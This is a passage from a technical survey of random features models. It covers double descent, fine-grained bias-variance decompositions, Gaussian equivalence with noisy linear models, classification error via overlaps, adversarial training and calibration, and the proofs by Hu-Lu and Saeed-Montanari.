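The column for B gives the error on a noiseless target. This error falls, rises to infinity at p = n and falls again. With noise, the model needs nearly twice as many features as samples before it does better than a model with p = n/6.

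Mei and Montanari simulated the noiseless case with n/d = 3, averaging over 20 instances at several values of d. They used λ = 10⁻³ and λ = 10⁻⁸, the latter to avoid numerical problems at λ = 0. The simulated errors followed the theoretical curve closely, including the peak where the number of features p equals n. In further plots of the formula, the peak shrinks as λ grows. When λ is optimal for each p, the peak disappears and the error falls steadily with p. At every fixed λ they tried, the error was lowest at the largest p.

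Very many features are preferable because, beyond p = n, extra features do not change the linear rule that the model computes on average. They only reduce the error from the particular draw of W, which is (h(n/d)F1² + τ² + F★²) · n/(p − n). This error goes to zero as p/n grows.

### Is the diverging term really a bias?

Mei and Montanari call F1²B a bias and stress that both bias and variance diverge at p = n. Their definition, one of several conventions, averages the prediction over the label noise only, with the inputs and W held fixed. It leads to the odd conclusion that a model can become more biased as it gains parameters.

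Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, treat three sources of randomness alike: the training inputs, the label noise and the first-layer weights. They define bias as the error of the prediction after it is averaged over all three. The rest of the error is variance, which they split into a part for each source and each combination of sources. This is the only split that treats the sources symmetrically. They then calculate every part for Gaussian inputs and a linear target, using the same random features.

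In their decomposition, the bias never increases with the width and stays finite at p = n. In the running example it equals h², with h evaluated at the smaller of p/d and n/d, so it falls from 1 with no features to 0.021 at p = n and then stays constant. Two variance terms diverge at p = n. One comes from the interaction between the inputs and the weights, and the other from the interaction between the inputs, the weights and the label noise. The error therefore peaks even without label noise, and label noise makes the peak worse.

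Adlam and Pennington also show why earlier accounts disagreed about the source of the diverging variance. It is a joint effect of the initial weights and the sampling of the training data, but splitting the variance in two assigns it to only one of them. Neal and colleagues conditioned on the training data, which makes it look like variance from the initial weights. Conditioning on the weights instead makes it look like variance from sampling.

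The peak is a joint effect of the random weights and the training sample, so averaging over either one removes it. If k models with independent weights fit the same data, averaging their predictions divides every variance term that involves the weights by k. In the running example with p = 2n, one model has an error of 0.83, and an average of ten has 0.25. A single model would need 11n features to match that. Averaging over models with independent training sets also removes the peak. Adlam and Pennington confirmed both effects in simulations with tanh features, d = 8,192 and n = 16,384. For a fixed number of models, averaging over weights is usually more efficient when the models are narrow, and averaging over training sets is more efficient when they are wide.

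None of this contradicts Mei and Montanari's formula, which gives the same total error. The dispute is about what to call the parts of that error, and the finer split is more informative because it correctly predicts the effect of averaging.

### More general data

The results so far all assume that the inputs have no preferred direction. Latourelle-Vigeant and Paquette (2023), in *Dyson Equation for Correlated Linearizations and Test Error of Random Features Regression*, drop that assumption by treating the training and test data as fixed, so that only the weights are random. They assume no distribution for the inputs or model for the labels. They do require the activation to be Lipschitz (its slope stays bounded), the features to have mean zero over the draw of the weights, and the norms of the data, label and feature matrices to stay bounded as the dimensions grow in proportion.

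Their tool is the matrix Dyson equation. The test error of ridge regression involves the inverse of a large random matrix. For a symmetric Gaussian matrix H with mean zero, the inverse R = (H − zI)⁻¹ satisfies HR − zR = I by definition. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026), which uses the same route, explains the next step. Stein's lemma, a form of integration by parts for Gaussian variables, turns the average of HR into an expression in R alone and the covariances of the entries of H. In high dimension R barely fluctuates when one looks at it through averages, so a fixed matrix M can take its place:

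−S(M)M − zM = I,

where S is a linear map that encodes those covariances. The unknown is now deterministic. The test error of random features is not a simple inverse of this kind, because it contains products of the training and test feature matrices. Latourelle-Vigeant and Paquette therefore build a larger matrix in which the feature matrices appear only linearly and whose inverse contains the required product as one block. This linearisation lacks some properties of an ordinary inverse, and much of their work goes into proving that its Dyson equation has a unique and stable solution.

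To state the result, let K be the matrix of expected feature products between training inputs, summed over the p features, and let δ be the ridge penalty on the sum of squared errors. The test error then approaches the sum of two terms. One is the test error of kernel ridge regression, the method that uses K itself in place of a finite set of random features, with a larger penalty δ′. The other is a variance that comes from the random weights. A rearrangement of their equation for the larger penalty gives

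p − pδ/δ′ = tr[K(K + δ′I)⁻¹],

which has the same form as the equation for the effective penalty s, with features in the place of samples. As p grows, δ′ approaches δ. When p is smaller than n, δ′ stays positive even as δ goes to zero, so a shortage of features also acts as a penalty. Latourelle-Vigeant and Paquette note that random features can still do worse than the kernel method, because of the variance term.

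The prediction closely matched experiments on four sets of labelled images (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) across widths and penalties. These experiments used sine features, 1,500 training images and 1,000 test images. The match was also close on synthetic data with the sign activation, which the theorem doesn't cover because the function has a jump.

That agreement supports a weaker claim than equivalence to a noisy linear model. Here the Gaussian surrogate matches the covariance of the features over random draws of W, with the images held fixed. K already contains all the nonlinear similarity between two images, so the surrogate need not be linear in the input. For isotropic inputs, K reduces, up to scale, to μ1²XXᵀ/d + μ★²I, which gives the noisy linear model again. For images it may not, and the formula then needs the full matrix K, computed from the data, whereas Mei and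 Montanari's formula needs only a few numbers.

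## What does it predict for classification and other losses?

The ridge regression formulas rest on an explicit solution for the readout. With the logistic loss, the fitted readout only satisfies

λθ = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢφ(xᵢ) / (1 + exp(yᵢ θ·φ(xᵢ))).

Here θ appears on both sides, and matrix operations cannot isolate it. The exact methods for such problems need Gaussian features, so theorists apply them to the noisy linear model and rely on the equivalence to extend the results to the nonlinear model.

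### One correlation fixes the classification error

Suppose the label is sign(ξ·x), where ξ has length one, and the activation has μ0 = 0. Whether the classifier is right about a new input depends on two numbers: the teacher's ν = ξ·x and the score ω = θ·φ(x). In the noisy linear model they are jointly Gaussian with mean zero. The variance of ν is 1, and

- the variance of ω is Q = μ1²‖Wᵀθ‖² + μ★²‖θ‖²
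- the covariance of ν and ω is M = μ1 ξ·Wᵀθ.

The p entries of θ therefore affect the error only through ‖Wᵀθ‖², ‖θ‖² and ξ·Wᵀθ. Physicists call such quantities overlaps. Gerace, Loureiro and colleagues used them to predict the test error for general convex losses in *Generalisation error in learning with random features and the hidden manifold model* (2020). For regression on ν, the squared error is 1 + Q − 2M.

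For classification, the error is the probability that ν and ω have opposite signs. Two standard Gaussians with correlation c are the projections of a round two-dimensional Gaussian vector onto two unit vectors at an angle arccos(c). Their signs differ when the random vector points into one of two wedges, each of angle arccos(c). Its direction is uniform over the full circle, 2π, so

error = 2 arccos(c)/(2π) = arccos(c)/π, with c = M/√Q.

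A correlation of 0.9 gives an error of 0.451/π, or about 14%. A correlation of 0.99 still gives 4.5%, because the error falls only like the square root of 1 − c, where c is the correlation.

In Gerace and colleagues' formula, the error depends on the noise term μ★²‖θ‖² as well as the angle between Wᵀθ and ξ, although they remark that it depends only on the angle. If Wᵀθ points exactly along ξ but the noise makes up 19% of Q, the correlation is √0.81 = 0.9, and the classifier still errs on 14% of inputs.

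### Two ways to find the overlaps

Physicists developed the replica method for spin glasses, which are magnets with random interactions. It assigns each readout θ a probability proportional to exp(−β × training objective), which concentrates on the minimiser as β grows. The normalising constant Z contains the information needed, but the average of log Z over data sets is hard to compute. The method computes this average as the derivative of log E[Zʳ] at r = 0. For a whole number r, Zʳ describes r copies of the readout that share one data set, and its average requires only the joint distribution of ν and the r scores. If these are Gaussian, the average depends on the readouts only through their overlaps. The last step, extending the formula from whole numbers to r = 0, has no general proof, but the method has a good record. Elizabeth Gardner used it in 1988 to calculate how widely a flat boundary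 can separate randomly labelled points, and Shcherbina and Tirozzi proved the result in 2003.

In the resulting equations, the loss appears only through a minimisation over one number:

η = argminₐ [(a − ω)²/(2V) + ℓ(y, a)].

Here ω is an example's score before it joins the training set, η is its score afterwards, and V measures how easily one example can move the fit. With the hinge loss, an example with yω above 1 leaves the fit unchanged. If yω is below 1 − V, the score moves by V towards the correct label, and if yω is in between, the score moves to the point where yη = 1. The equations give both the test error, which depends on ω, and the training error, which depends on η.

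The second tool is the convex Gaussian min-max theorem, which is rigorous. A convex loss equals a maximum over an auxiliary number v, ℓ(y, ω) = maxᵥ [vω − ℓ*(y, v)], where ℓ* is another convex function. Training then becomes a problem of the form

min over θ, max over v, of v·Gθ + ψ(θ, v),

where G is an n × p matrix of independent Gaussians, once a change of variables has absorbed the feature covariance. *Precise Error Analysis of Regularized M-estimators in High-dimensions* (2016) calls this the primary problem. The auxiliary problem replaces v·Gθ with ‖θ‖ g·v + ‖v‖ h·θ, where g and h are Gaussian vectors, so n + p random numbers take the place of np. Gordon proved an inequality between the two optimal values in 1988, but it bounds the primary value on one side only. *The Gaussian min-max theorem in the Presence of Convexity* (2014) bounds it on both sides when ψ is convex in θ and concave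 in v and both range over convex sets. As *A Novel Gaussian Min-Max Theorem and its Applications* (2024) explains, convexity also makes the solutions comparable: if the auxiliary solution lies in some region with high probability, so does the primary one. Error calculations need this second property, because the test error depends on the solution and not on the optimal value.

Dhifallah and Lu applied this theorem to the noisy linear model and confirmed the replica formulas for convex losses. Three of the four numbers in their final problem describe the score, which behaves like μ0ϑ + μ1qS + bH, where S is the teacher's Gaussian variable and H is an independent one. The loss enters through a minimisation over a single number, as in the replica equations. They had to assume that the nonlinear model is equivalent to the noisy linear one, because the existing equivalence theorem covered only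 readouts fixed in advance, not those fitted to the data.

### The hidden manifold model

Gerace and colleagues' calculation also applies to a model of structured data. Real inputs tend to lie near a surface of lower dimension than the space they are in. In the hidden manifold model, which Sebastian Goldt and colleagues introduced, each data point starts as d hidden Gaussian numbers x. The learner receives only the p numbers σ(Wx), while the label depends on x. A linear classifier on such data is a random features model, with p now the dimension of the data.

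With d/p = 0.1, the activation erf and the squared loss, Gerace and colleagues found that the error at the best penalty levels off at 0.0325 as n grows. The previous section's formulas give the same value. The features leave a share h(p/d) of the variance of ξ·x unexplained, so the best readout has correlation √(1 − h) with ξ·x. For erf, μ★²/μ1² ≈ 0.095 and h(10) ≈ 0.0104. The correlation is therefore about 0.9948, which gives an error of arccos(0.9948)/π ≈ 0.0325.

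They also found good performance with fewer samples than data dimensions, as long as the number of samples n was at least roughly the hidden dimension d. The hidden dimension therefore determines how much data this problem needs.

### Simulations, and a better choice of weights

Gerace and colleagues simulated the original nonlinear model and the noisy linear one at d = 200 and n = 600, with sign features, a sign teacher and the logistic loss. Both models' training losses and test errors matched the theoretical curves across a range of widths. At the same ratio, n/d = 3, the logistic loss gave a lower test error than the squared loss except near the logistic loss's own error peak. With very many features and the best penalties, the difference was about one percentage point.

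The theory also covers weights other than independent Gaussians, since W enters the formulas only through the eigenvalues of WWᵀ. Gerace and colleagues compared Gaussian weights with orthogonal ones, for which the nonzero eigenvalues of WWᵀ are all equal. The orthogonal weights always gave a lower error and reached the wide limit with fewer features. Simulations at d = 256 with two deterministic orthogonal matrices, Hadamard and discrete cosine, agreed with the prediction.

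The noisy linear model explains why. Along a direction where WᵀW has eigenvalue e, the features leave a share κ/(e + κ) of the input's variance unexplained, with κ = μ★²/μ1². This share is convex in e, so for a given average eigenvalue the total unexplained variance is smallest when all the eigenvalues are equal. The table gives the resulting error floor for sign features and a sign teacher with unlimited examples.

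| p/d | Gaussian weights | Orthogonal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.7% | 20.6% |
| 3 | 15.0% | 13.1% |
| 10 | 7.8% | 7.5% |

The advantage is large for narrow models and nearly gone at ten features per input dimension.

### Where the peak moves

With the squared loss and a weak penalty, the test error peaks at p = n, where the model can first solve n equations in p unknowns. A classifier only needs the right sign for each example, which gives n inequalities and takes fewer features to satisfy. Gerace and colleagues found that with the logistic loss, the peak lies where the training data become linearly separable, meaning that some readout classifies every example correctly. When n/d is very small, the labels are effectively random with respect to the features, and the threshold is p/n = 1/2, the value Thomas Cover derived in the 1960s. As n/d grows, the labels become more predictable and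 the threshold falls.

*The generalization error of max-margin linear classifiers*, by Montanari, Ruan, Sohn and Yan, gives the threshold for Gaussian features:

p/n = min over c of E[max(0, −cYG − Z)²].

G is the part of the teacher's signal that the features can express, scaled to variance one. Y is the label, and Z is an independent standard Gaussian. If Y is a coin flip, the best c is 0 and the expression equals half of E[Z²], which is the value 1/2 that Cover found. For sign features, a sign teacher and n/d = 3, solving the condition gives p/n ≈ 0.37, consistent with the peak that Dhifallah and Lu found at about 0.4.

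Beyond the threshold, many readouts fit every label. Gradient descent on the unpenalised logistic loss converges in direction to the max-margin classifier, the unit-length θ that maximises the margin, which is the smallest value of yᵢ θ·φ(xᵢ). The tools above do not apply directly because they handle averages over examples, not minima. The analysis therefore fixes a target margin m and minimises the average of max(0, m − yᵢ θ·φ(xᵢ))² over readouts of length at most one. The min-max theorem handles this averaged problem, and the largest m for which its minimum is zero is the maximum margin.

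The predicted test error falls steadily as the number of features grows. Simulations with ReLU features at d = 200 and d = 400 agreed closely with this prediction. A sharper test used a different activation, built from three functions of max(u, 0), with the same μ1 and μ★ as the ReLU. Its margins and errors were very close to the ReLU's, as the equivalence requires. The classical margin-based bound on the error was always above 1 in these experiments, so it was uninformative.

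In the wide limit, the classifier behaves like a linear one on the raw inputs that maximises

minᵢ [μ1yᵢ b·xᵢ + μ★uᵢ], subject to ‖b‖² + ‖u‖²/d = 1.

Each example has its own allowance uᵢ, which can make up for the example being on the wrong side of the boundary, but allowances use up part of a fixed budget. This is the classification counterpart of the built-in ridge penalty. The model fits every training label, yet on new inputs it acts like a linear classifier that tolerates some mistakes. The transfer to nonlinear features was a conjecture in 2019. *Universality of max-margin classifiers* (Montanari, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) proved it for a class of smooth activations that excludes the ReLU.

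### Inputs that an adversary can move

*The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (Hassani and Javanmard, 2022) studies an adversary that can shift each input by any vector of length up to ε. The model is trained on the worst-case squared error and tested under the same attack. The inputs are Gaussian, the teacher is linear with label noise of variance τ², and the features are ReLUs with the mean subtracted.

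The first step is to solve the adversary's problem. In high dimension, a small shift changes the sign of few entries of Wx, so the score is almost linear in the shift. The worst-case error is then the ordinary absolute error plus ε times the length of the score's gradient, and this length is nearly the same for almost all inputs. Gaussian features replace the original ones only after this step, and the min-max theorem then reduces training to a problem in five numbers.

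The order of these steps matters because making the replacement first would underestimate how sensitive the model is to an attack. Averaged over inputs, the squared length of the gradient is about ¼‖Wᵀθ‖² + ¼‖θ‖², apart from a term along the all-ones direction. In the noisy linear model, the noise z does not depend on x, so the squared length is only ¼‖Wᵀθ‖².

Their formula matched simulations at d = 100 and n = 300. Without an adversary, it recovers double descent, and the widest models are best. With one, extra features can hurt:

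- For noiseless labels, n/d = 3 and ε up to 0.5, the best width is finite, and the error rises beyond it.
- For ε of 1 or more, the trained model does worse at every width than a model that always predicts zero.
- With ε = 0.1 and a hundred or more samples per input dimension, the error in one of their settings rises with width over the whole range.

Always predicting zero does well here because no attack can change the prediction. With ε = 1 and τ² = 0.5, predicting zero has an error of 1.5, while the true rule ξ·x has a worst-case error of about 2.6.

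### How far to trust the predicted probabilities

A logistic classifier also outputs a probability, 1/(1 + exp(−ω)). In *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*, Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) asked whether these probabilities are calibrated, meaning that 75% of the inputs given a probability of 75% belong to the class. They studied erf features with n/d = 2 and labels so noisy that even the true rule misclassifies 33% of inputs.

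The same pair of Gaussians also gives the classifier's calibration. Given the score ω, the teacher's variable ν is Gaussian with mean Mω/Q and variance 1 − M²/Q, and the calibration follows from averaging the true class probability over ν. A predicted probability of 75% corresponds to a score of about 1.1. If the penalty is weak and the readout is very large, Q is so large that a score of 1.1 lies almost on the decision boundary. The true probability there averages about one half, so the classifier is overconfident by about 25 percentage points. Clarté and colleagues found this worst case at the separability threshold.

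Choosing λ to minimise the classification error removes the peak in that error but leaves a peak in the miscalibration. Choosing λ to minimise the test loss gives better calibrated probabilities but slightly lower accuracy. Temperature scaling, which takes less computation, divides all scores by a constant T fitted on held-out data. It leaves the classification error unchanged because the correlation M/√Q does not depend on T. When applied to the most accurate classifier, it removed the peak in the miscalibration and left a miscalibration of about 0.1%. Averaging over many plausible readouts (the empirical Bayes method) gave slightly better calibration, but it requires sampling in p dimensions, which takes a lot of computation. The Laplace approximation, which replaces that sampling with a Gaussian centred on the fitted readout, was unreliable because it always lowers the classifier's confidence.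 This helps an overconfident classifier but harms a well-calibrated one.

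## How is the equivalence proved?

The central limit theorem behind the equivalence applies to a readout chosen in advance, but the error curves describe readouts fitted to data. A proof has to extend the argument to fitted readouts.

### A central limit theorem for a fixed readout

Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues (2020), in *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks*, proved the central limit theorem for the hidden manifold model of the previous section. Take a readout θ with entries of order one and a teacher direction ξ. The theorem concerns the pair

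(θ·σ(Wx)/√p, ξ·x),

which is the score together with the teacher's signal. It bounds the distance between the distribution of this pair and the Gaussian distribution with the same means and covariances.

The rows of W must have length one, and the activation needs three derivatives and a few finite moments. A Lipschitz activation such as the ReLU also qualifies, at the price of a slower rate. W can be any fixed matrix, including one that came out of training, but its structure enters the bound. One of the terms is

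(1 + Σ(wᵢ·wⱼ)⁴)/√p, summed over all pairs i ≠ j.

For random W the inner products have size 1/√d, so the sum is about 3(p/d)² and the whole term shrinks like 1/√p. Two identical rows would add 2 to the sum. The term therefore still goes to zero when some features are strongly correlated, provided the number of such pairs is well below √p.

When the quadratic coefficient μ2 is nonzero, as for the ReLU, the bound is small only if the readout is also nearly perpendicular to the all-ones vector, the direction in which the quadratic parts of all the features add up. Odd activations, for which μ2 = 0, do not need this condition, and with random W their distance from the Gaussian is of order 1/√p.

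### What a fixed readout leaves open

The theorem applies to a given θ. Goldt and colleagues conjectured that the scores stay Gaussian when θ is learned by minimising a training loss or by one-pass stochastic gradient descent, which uses each example once. One-pass training is the easier case because the current weights are independent of the next example, whereas a readout that minimises a training loss depends on all the examples at once.

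This is only partly a problem for the test error, because a fresh input is independent of the fitted readout. The theorem therefore applies to that input if the readout is spread over many features. The test error then depends only on the variance Q of the score and its covariance M with the teacher's signal, the two overlaps from the previous section. But the readout fitted to σ(Wx) and the one fitted to the noisy linear features are different vectors, and the theorem does not imply that they have the same Q and M.

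Training scores are not Gaussian. With the hinge loss, the previous section's equations imply that a positive fraction of the training set has yη = 1 exactly, which cannot happen under a Gaussian distribution. Hu and Lu plotted the training scores for tanh features and the logistic loss, with d = 600, p = 900 and n = 1,800. The histograms were visibly non-Gaussian, and more so when the penalty was weaker. Saeed and Montanari (2022), in *Universality of Empirical Risk Minimization*, point out that training scores are non-Gaussian even when the features are exactly Gaussian. A proof therefore can't rely on the training scores being Gaussian in both models.

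### Reading the test error off a minimum

Hu and Lu get around the difficulty by working with the minimum of the training objective, which is a single number and easier to control than a vector of p weights. They add two small terms to the objective:

Φ(τ₁, τ₂) = minimum over θ of [Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, θ·φ(xᵢ)/√p) + Σⱼ h(θⱼ) + τ₁pQ(θ) + τ₂pM(θ)].

Here h is the penalty on each weight, and Q(θ) and M(θ) are the overlaps computed in the noisy linear model. The extra terms are used only in the proof, not in training.

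Let θ̂ be the minimiser when both τ's are zero. It is also a candidate in the perturbed problem, so Φ(τ, 0) ≤ Φ(0, 0) + τpQ(θ̂) for any τ, positive or negative. Dividing by τ gives, for τ > 0,

[Φ(τ, 0) − Φ(0, 0)]/(τp) ≤ Q(θ̂) ≤ [Φ(0, 0) − Φ(−τ, 0)]/(τp).

The overlap Q lies between two slopes of the minimum Φ/p. If Φ/p converges to a function that is differentiable at zero, both slopes converge to its derivative, and so does Q. The same argument gives the limit of M. So it is enough to show that Φ/p has the same limit for both kinds of features at every small τ₁ and τ₂.

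A negative τ₁ subtracts a quadratic term from the objective. Hu and Lu keep τ₁ small enough in magnitude that the penalty outweighs this term and the problem stays convex.

### Swapping the examples one at a time

Hu and Lu compare the two minima using the Lindeberg method, which replaces the random variables that a quantity depends on one at a time. Let Φₖ be the minimum when the first k training examples have noisy linear features and the others have nonlinear ones. Then Φ₀ is the minimum for the random features model, Φₙ is the minimum for the noisy linear model, and it takes n swaps to get from one to the other.

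One example changes the minimum by an amount of order one, and so changes Φ/p by about 1/p. Over n swaps, with n proportional to p, these changes could add up to order one, so the proof has to show that the two versions of an example have nearly the same average effect.

Leave-one-out estimates make the cancellation visible. Remove example k altogether, and let θ₋ₖ be the readout fitted to the remaining n − 1 examples. It is independent of both versions of example k. Let ω = θ₋ₖ·φ(xₖ)/√p be the example's score under this readout. Putting the example back raises the minimum by approximately

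min over z of [ℓ(yₖ, z) + (z − ω)²/(2γ)], with γ = φ(xₖ)ᵀH⁻¹φ(xₖ)/p,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the objective at θ₋ₖ. The second term is the cheapest price, in the rest of the objective, of moving the example's score from ω to z. The replica method arrives at the same minimisation, with V in the place of γ.

In high dimension γ hardly varies and is nearly the same for both versions of the example, so the remaining step is to compare the average of a fixed function of ω and the teacher's signal. Since θ₋ₖ is independent of example k, the central limit theorem applies, and this average is nearly the same for the two versions. With the squared loss ½(y − z)², the function is the quadratic (y − ω)²/(2(1 + γ)), so matching second moments is enough, and the central limit theorem is needed only for other losses.

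The quadratic approximation, the fluctuations of γ and the central limit theorem each contribute an error of at most polylog(p)/√p to the change in Φ, where polylog(p) stands for some power of log p. Dividing by p and adding up n swaps gives polylog(p)/√p in total. The theorem states this as a comparison of probabilities, for any constant c and any ε between 0 and 1 (once p ≥ 1/ε²):

P(|Φ₀/p − c| ≥ 2ε) ≤ P(|Φₙ/p − c| ≥ ε) + polylog(p)/(ε√p).

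The reverse inequality holds as well, so if one minimum settles at c, the other does too.

This rate applies to the training objective. Hu and Lu state the result for the test error only as a limit, and it relies on a central limit theorem that converges more slowly. When the output is a sign, as in classification, the theorem's error bound is of order p^(−1/8), up to logarithms. At p = 10,000 that is 0.32, which would be too large to be a useful guarantee, although the simulations agree closely at a few hundred dimensions.

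### Why the readout has to be spread out

Hu and Lu used Stein's method instead of adapting the existing central limit theorem because they wanted a bound that shows explicitly how the error depends on the largest readout weight. Integration by parts shows that a standard Gaussian variable S satisfies E[Sψ(S)] = E[ψ′(S)] for every smooth function ψ. A variable that nearly satisfies this identity for the right functions ψ is nearly Gaussian.

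Let S be the score scaled to variance one. We compute E[Sψ(S)] one feature at a time. For feature i, we subtract from every other projection wⱼ·x the part that wᵢ·x predicts. The remainders are uncorrelated with wᵢ·x, and for Gaussian inputs they are therefore independent of it. Feature i has mean zero when the activation is odd, so its product with any function of the remainders averages to zero. This leaves only the small correction from the subtraction, and summing these corrections over i gives E[ψ′(S)] up to an error proportional to the largest weight divided by √p.

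The fitted readout must therefore have no very large weight, and Hu and Lu call proving this a nontrivial challenge. A rough argument shows why random first-layer weights help. If we fit the readout without feature j and then add it, the feature's weight depends mainly on Σₜ rₜσ(wⱼ·xₜ)/√p, where rₜ is the slope of the loss at example t. Because wⱼ is random and was not used in the earlier fit, the n terms have mean zero and their sum is of order one. The largest of p such sums grows only like a power of log p.

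The central limit theorem holds for any W whose rows are nearly perpendicular and whose largest singular value is not too big. The proof uses the randomness of W only to establish these two properties and to bound the largest weight.

### Which assumptions are artefacts?

Hu and Lu's list of assumptions is long, and some of it reflects the method of proof more than the phenomenon.

| Assumption | What the proof uses it for | Can a proof do without it? |
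|---|---|---|
| Gaussian inputs | Uncorrelated projections are independent | Only by assuming directly that scores are nearly Gaussian |
| Gaussian W, independent of the data | Nearly perpendicular rows, spread-out readout | Hu and Lu say sub-Gaussian rows need only extra effort |
| Odd activation | Features with mean zero, no quadratic term in their covariance | Artefact |
| Three bounded derivatives of the activation | Taylor expansions in the central limit theorem | Probably an artefact |
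| Convex loss with three derivatives | Quadratic approximation when an example joins | Yes, for the training error |
| Strongly convex penalty | A unique readout that moves little in a swap | Yes, for the training error |
| Single-index teacher | The label depends on one Gaussian number | Yes, a few directions also work |
| Differentiable limit of Φ/p | Reading Q and M from slopes | A condition on the Gaussian model only |

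The ReLU and the sign function violate one or both of the conditions on the activation, so the earlier simulations with them support treating those conditions as artefacts of the proof. The squared and logistic losses satisfy the conditions on the loss, but the hinge loss doesn't, because it has a kink.

The proof can fail when W depends on the data. If training has aligned some rows of W with the teacher's direction, the inner products that the proof needs to be small are no longer small.

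### Losses that are not convex

Hu and Lu need convexity because they control the minimum value by controlling how far the minimiser moves. With a non-convex loss, a tiny change in the data can move the minimiser to a distant point while barely changing the minimum value. Saeed and Montanari therefore track only the minimum value. They replace it with a smooth approximation, an average over all readouts that gives nearly all its weight to the best ones.

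They also replace the n swaps by a continuous path. Let φ be the features of an example, with mean zero for simplicity, and let g be an independent Gaussian vector with the same covariance. Along the path the example has the features

u = sin(t)φ + cos(t)g,

as t runs from 0 to π/2. The covariance of u never changes, since sin² + cos² = 1. The rate of change of u is cos(t)φ − sin(t)g, which is uncorrelated with u. If φ were Gaussian, the two would be independent, and the average minimum would stay constant along the path. The proof shows that nearly Gaussian scores are enough to keep the change small.

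The proof relies on pointwise normality. Saeed and Montanari call a set of readouts a domain of Gaussianity if the distribution of θ·φ(x), for a fresh input x, approaches a Gaussian uniformly over all θ in the set. The condition concerns one fixed readout at a time, so it avoids the non-Gaussian training scores. They prove that if the minimisation runs over a subset of such a domain, the minimum has the same limit for φ and for the Gaussian features.

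The loss may be any nonnegative Lipschitz function, or a locally Lipschitz one that grows polynomially. This covers the squared, logistic and hinge losses, and non-convex ones such as (y − tanh(θ·φ))². The prediction may combine a fixed number of scores, as in a network that applies a narrow trainable layer to random features. For random features, the activation must be smooth with mean zero but need not be odd.

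The equivalence is harder to prove for the test error, because a non-convex problem can have many minimisers with different test errors. Saeed and Montanari give several conditions, each sufficient for the test errors to match. One uses Hu and Lu's device of adding the test error, times a small number s, to the objective, and requires the limiting minimum to be differentiable in s. Another is that, in the Gaussian model, any readout with a different test error has a clearly higher training objective. When the model can fit all the training data, they prove only that the smallest test error among all readouts that nearly fit the data is the same in both models, and likewise the largest, if the corresponding Gaussian value varies continuously with the allowed training error. This does not determine the test error of the readout that gradient descent finds.

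In simulations with n = 200 and the tanh loss above, the training and test errors of random features and Gaussian features agreed very closely across a range of widths. The fitted readouts stayed spread out, although nothing forced them to.

### From averages to margins

These theorems don't cover the max-margin classifier, because its objective is a minimum over the training set, which one bad example can determine. Let F(m) be the smallest mean squared shortfall from a target margin m, which is the minimum of the averaged problem from the previous section. The maximum margin is the largest m with F(m) = 0.

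F is an ordinary training objective, so the equivalence holds for it, but this does not show that the two models have matching margins. The margin is the largest m at which F(m) is zero. Suppose F(m) is zero up to m = 1 in one model, while in the other it is zero up to m = 0.5 and then one millionth until m = 1. The two functions are almost identical, but the first model's margin is twice the second's.

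Montanari and colleagues rule this out by counting support vectors. By duality, the margin of a separable data set is the minimum of ‖Σᵢ uᵢyᵢφ(xᵢ)‖ over nonnegative weights u that sum to one. With high probability this norm is at least c₁√n‖u‖ − c₂ for every such u, whereas equal weights give a norm of at most c₃. The minimising weights u* therefore satisfy ‖u*‖ ≤ c/√n, with c = (c₂ + c₃)/c₁. The support vectors are the examples with u*ᵢ > 0. Since the weights sum to one, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that there are at least n/c² of them.

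The margin is therefore a weighted average over a number of examples proportional to n. Let θ be the readout that achieves F(m), and let sᵢ be the amount by which example i falls short of m. The margin is at least Σᵢ u*ᵢyᵢθ·φ(xᵢ), which is at least m − Σᵢ u*ᵢsᵢ. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz once more gives

margin ≥ m − c√F(m).

A tiny F(m) now forces the margin to be close to m, so the jump from 1 to 0.5 cannot occur. Montanari and colleagues prove that the test error also matches when the data are separable. They assume a twice-differentiable activation with μ0 = μ2 = 0, which holds for smooth odd functions, but they expect the method to work without the conditions on μ0 and μ2.

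### Directions along which the features are not Gaussian

Pointwise normality requires restricting the readout θ, and the restriction depends on the feature map. For random features, Saeed and Montanari allow every θ of bounded length whose largest weight is at most a constant times p^(−α), for any fixed α > 0. With p = 10,000 and α = 1/4, a readout of length one could have weights up to about 0.1, ten times the typical size.

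Neural tangent features have a different domain. They come from a first-order Taylor expansion of a two-layer network with m neurons around its random initial weights, which gives the features

σ′(w₁·x)x, …, σ′(wₘ·x)x.

There are p = md features. If m is proportional to d, then p and n are of order d², so the features trace out a d-dimensional surface in a space of about d² dimensions. The readout can be written as a d × m matrix T, which gives the score xᵀTσ′(Wx). The score is nearly Gaussian if the largest singular value of T is at most of order 1/√d. This condition forces a T of length one to spread over a number of directions proportional to d. If T has only one nonzero column, the score is a product of a linear function of x and σ′(w₁·x), which is not Gaussian. In the simulations, the errors matched for these features too, with d = 30 and tanh. The theorem requires μ1 = μ2 = 0, which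 tanh violates, so the proof does not cover those simulations.

Two examples by Saeed and Montanari show what happens outside the domain. In the first, the features are a random coordinate vector multiplied by ±√p, and every readout weight must be ±1/√p. The score is always +1 or −1, so its average absolute value is 1. With Gaussian features of the same covariance, some readout makes that average 0.80 or lower. In the second, the features are p independent random signs, the readout has length one, and the loss is zero only when the score is ±1. Reading out a single feature gives zero training loss. With Gaussian features and enough examples per feature, no readout brings the training loss close to zero.

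In the second example the features are very well behaved and most readouts give Gaussian scores. The equivalence fails because minimising the loss selects one of the few readouts that don't. Saeed and Montanari's theorem shows that this is essentially the only way the training error can differ, so the question becomes where the minimiser lies.

With random features, no penalty and p larger than n by a fixed factor, many readouts produce the same training scores. Saeed and Montanari show that if one minimiser has bounded length, there is also a spread-out one, whose largest weight is at most of order p^(−α), for any α below 1/8. In other problems, a concentrated readout may fit the data better than any spread-out one. Counterexamples with quadratic sample sizes and low-dimensional targets rely on this, since a T built from a few directions has a largest singular value far above 1/√d.

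## What changes when the data grow faster than the input dimension?

In the proportional regime, the model learns only the linear part of the target, however large the fixed ratio n/d is. Real data sets often contain far more examples than each input has coordinates, and with that much data a nonlinear model can learn more. For the squared loss, a Gaussian surrogate still predicts the error, but it becomes a noisy polynomial model of the input, whose degree rises with the amount of data.

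### Kernels in the proportional regime

The effect is easiest to see with infinitely many features, where ridge regression on random features becomes kernel ridge regression. Its n × n matrix K has entries

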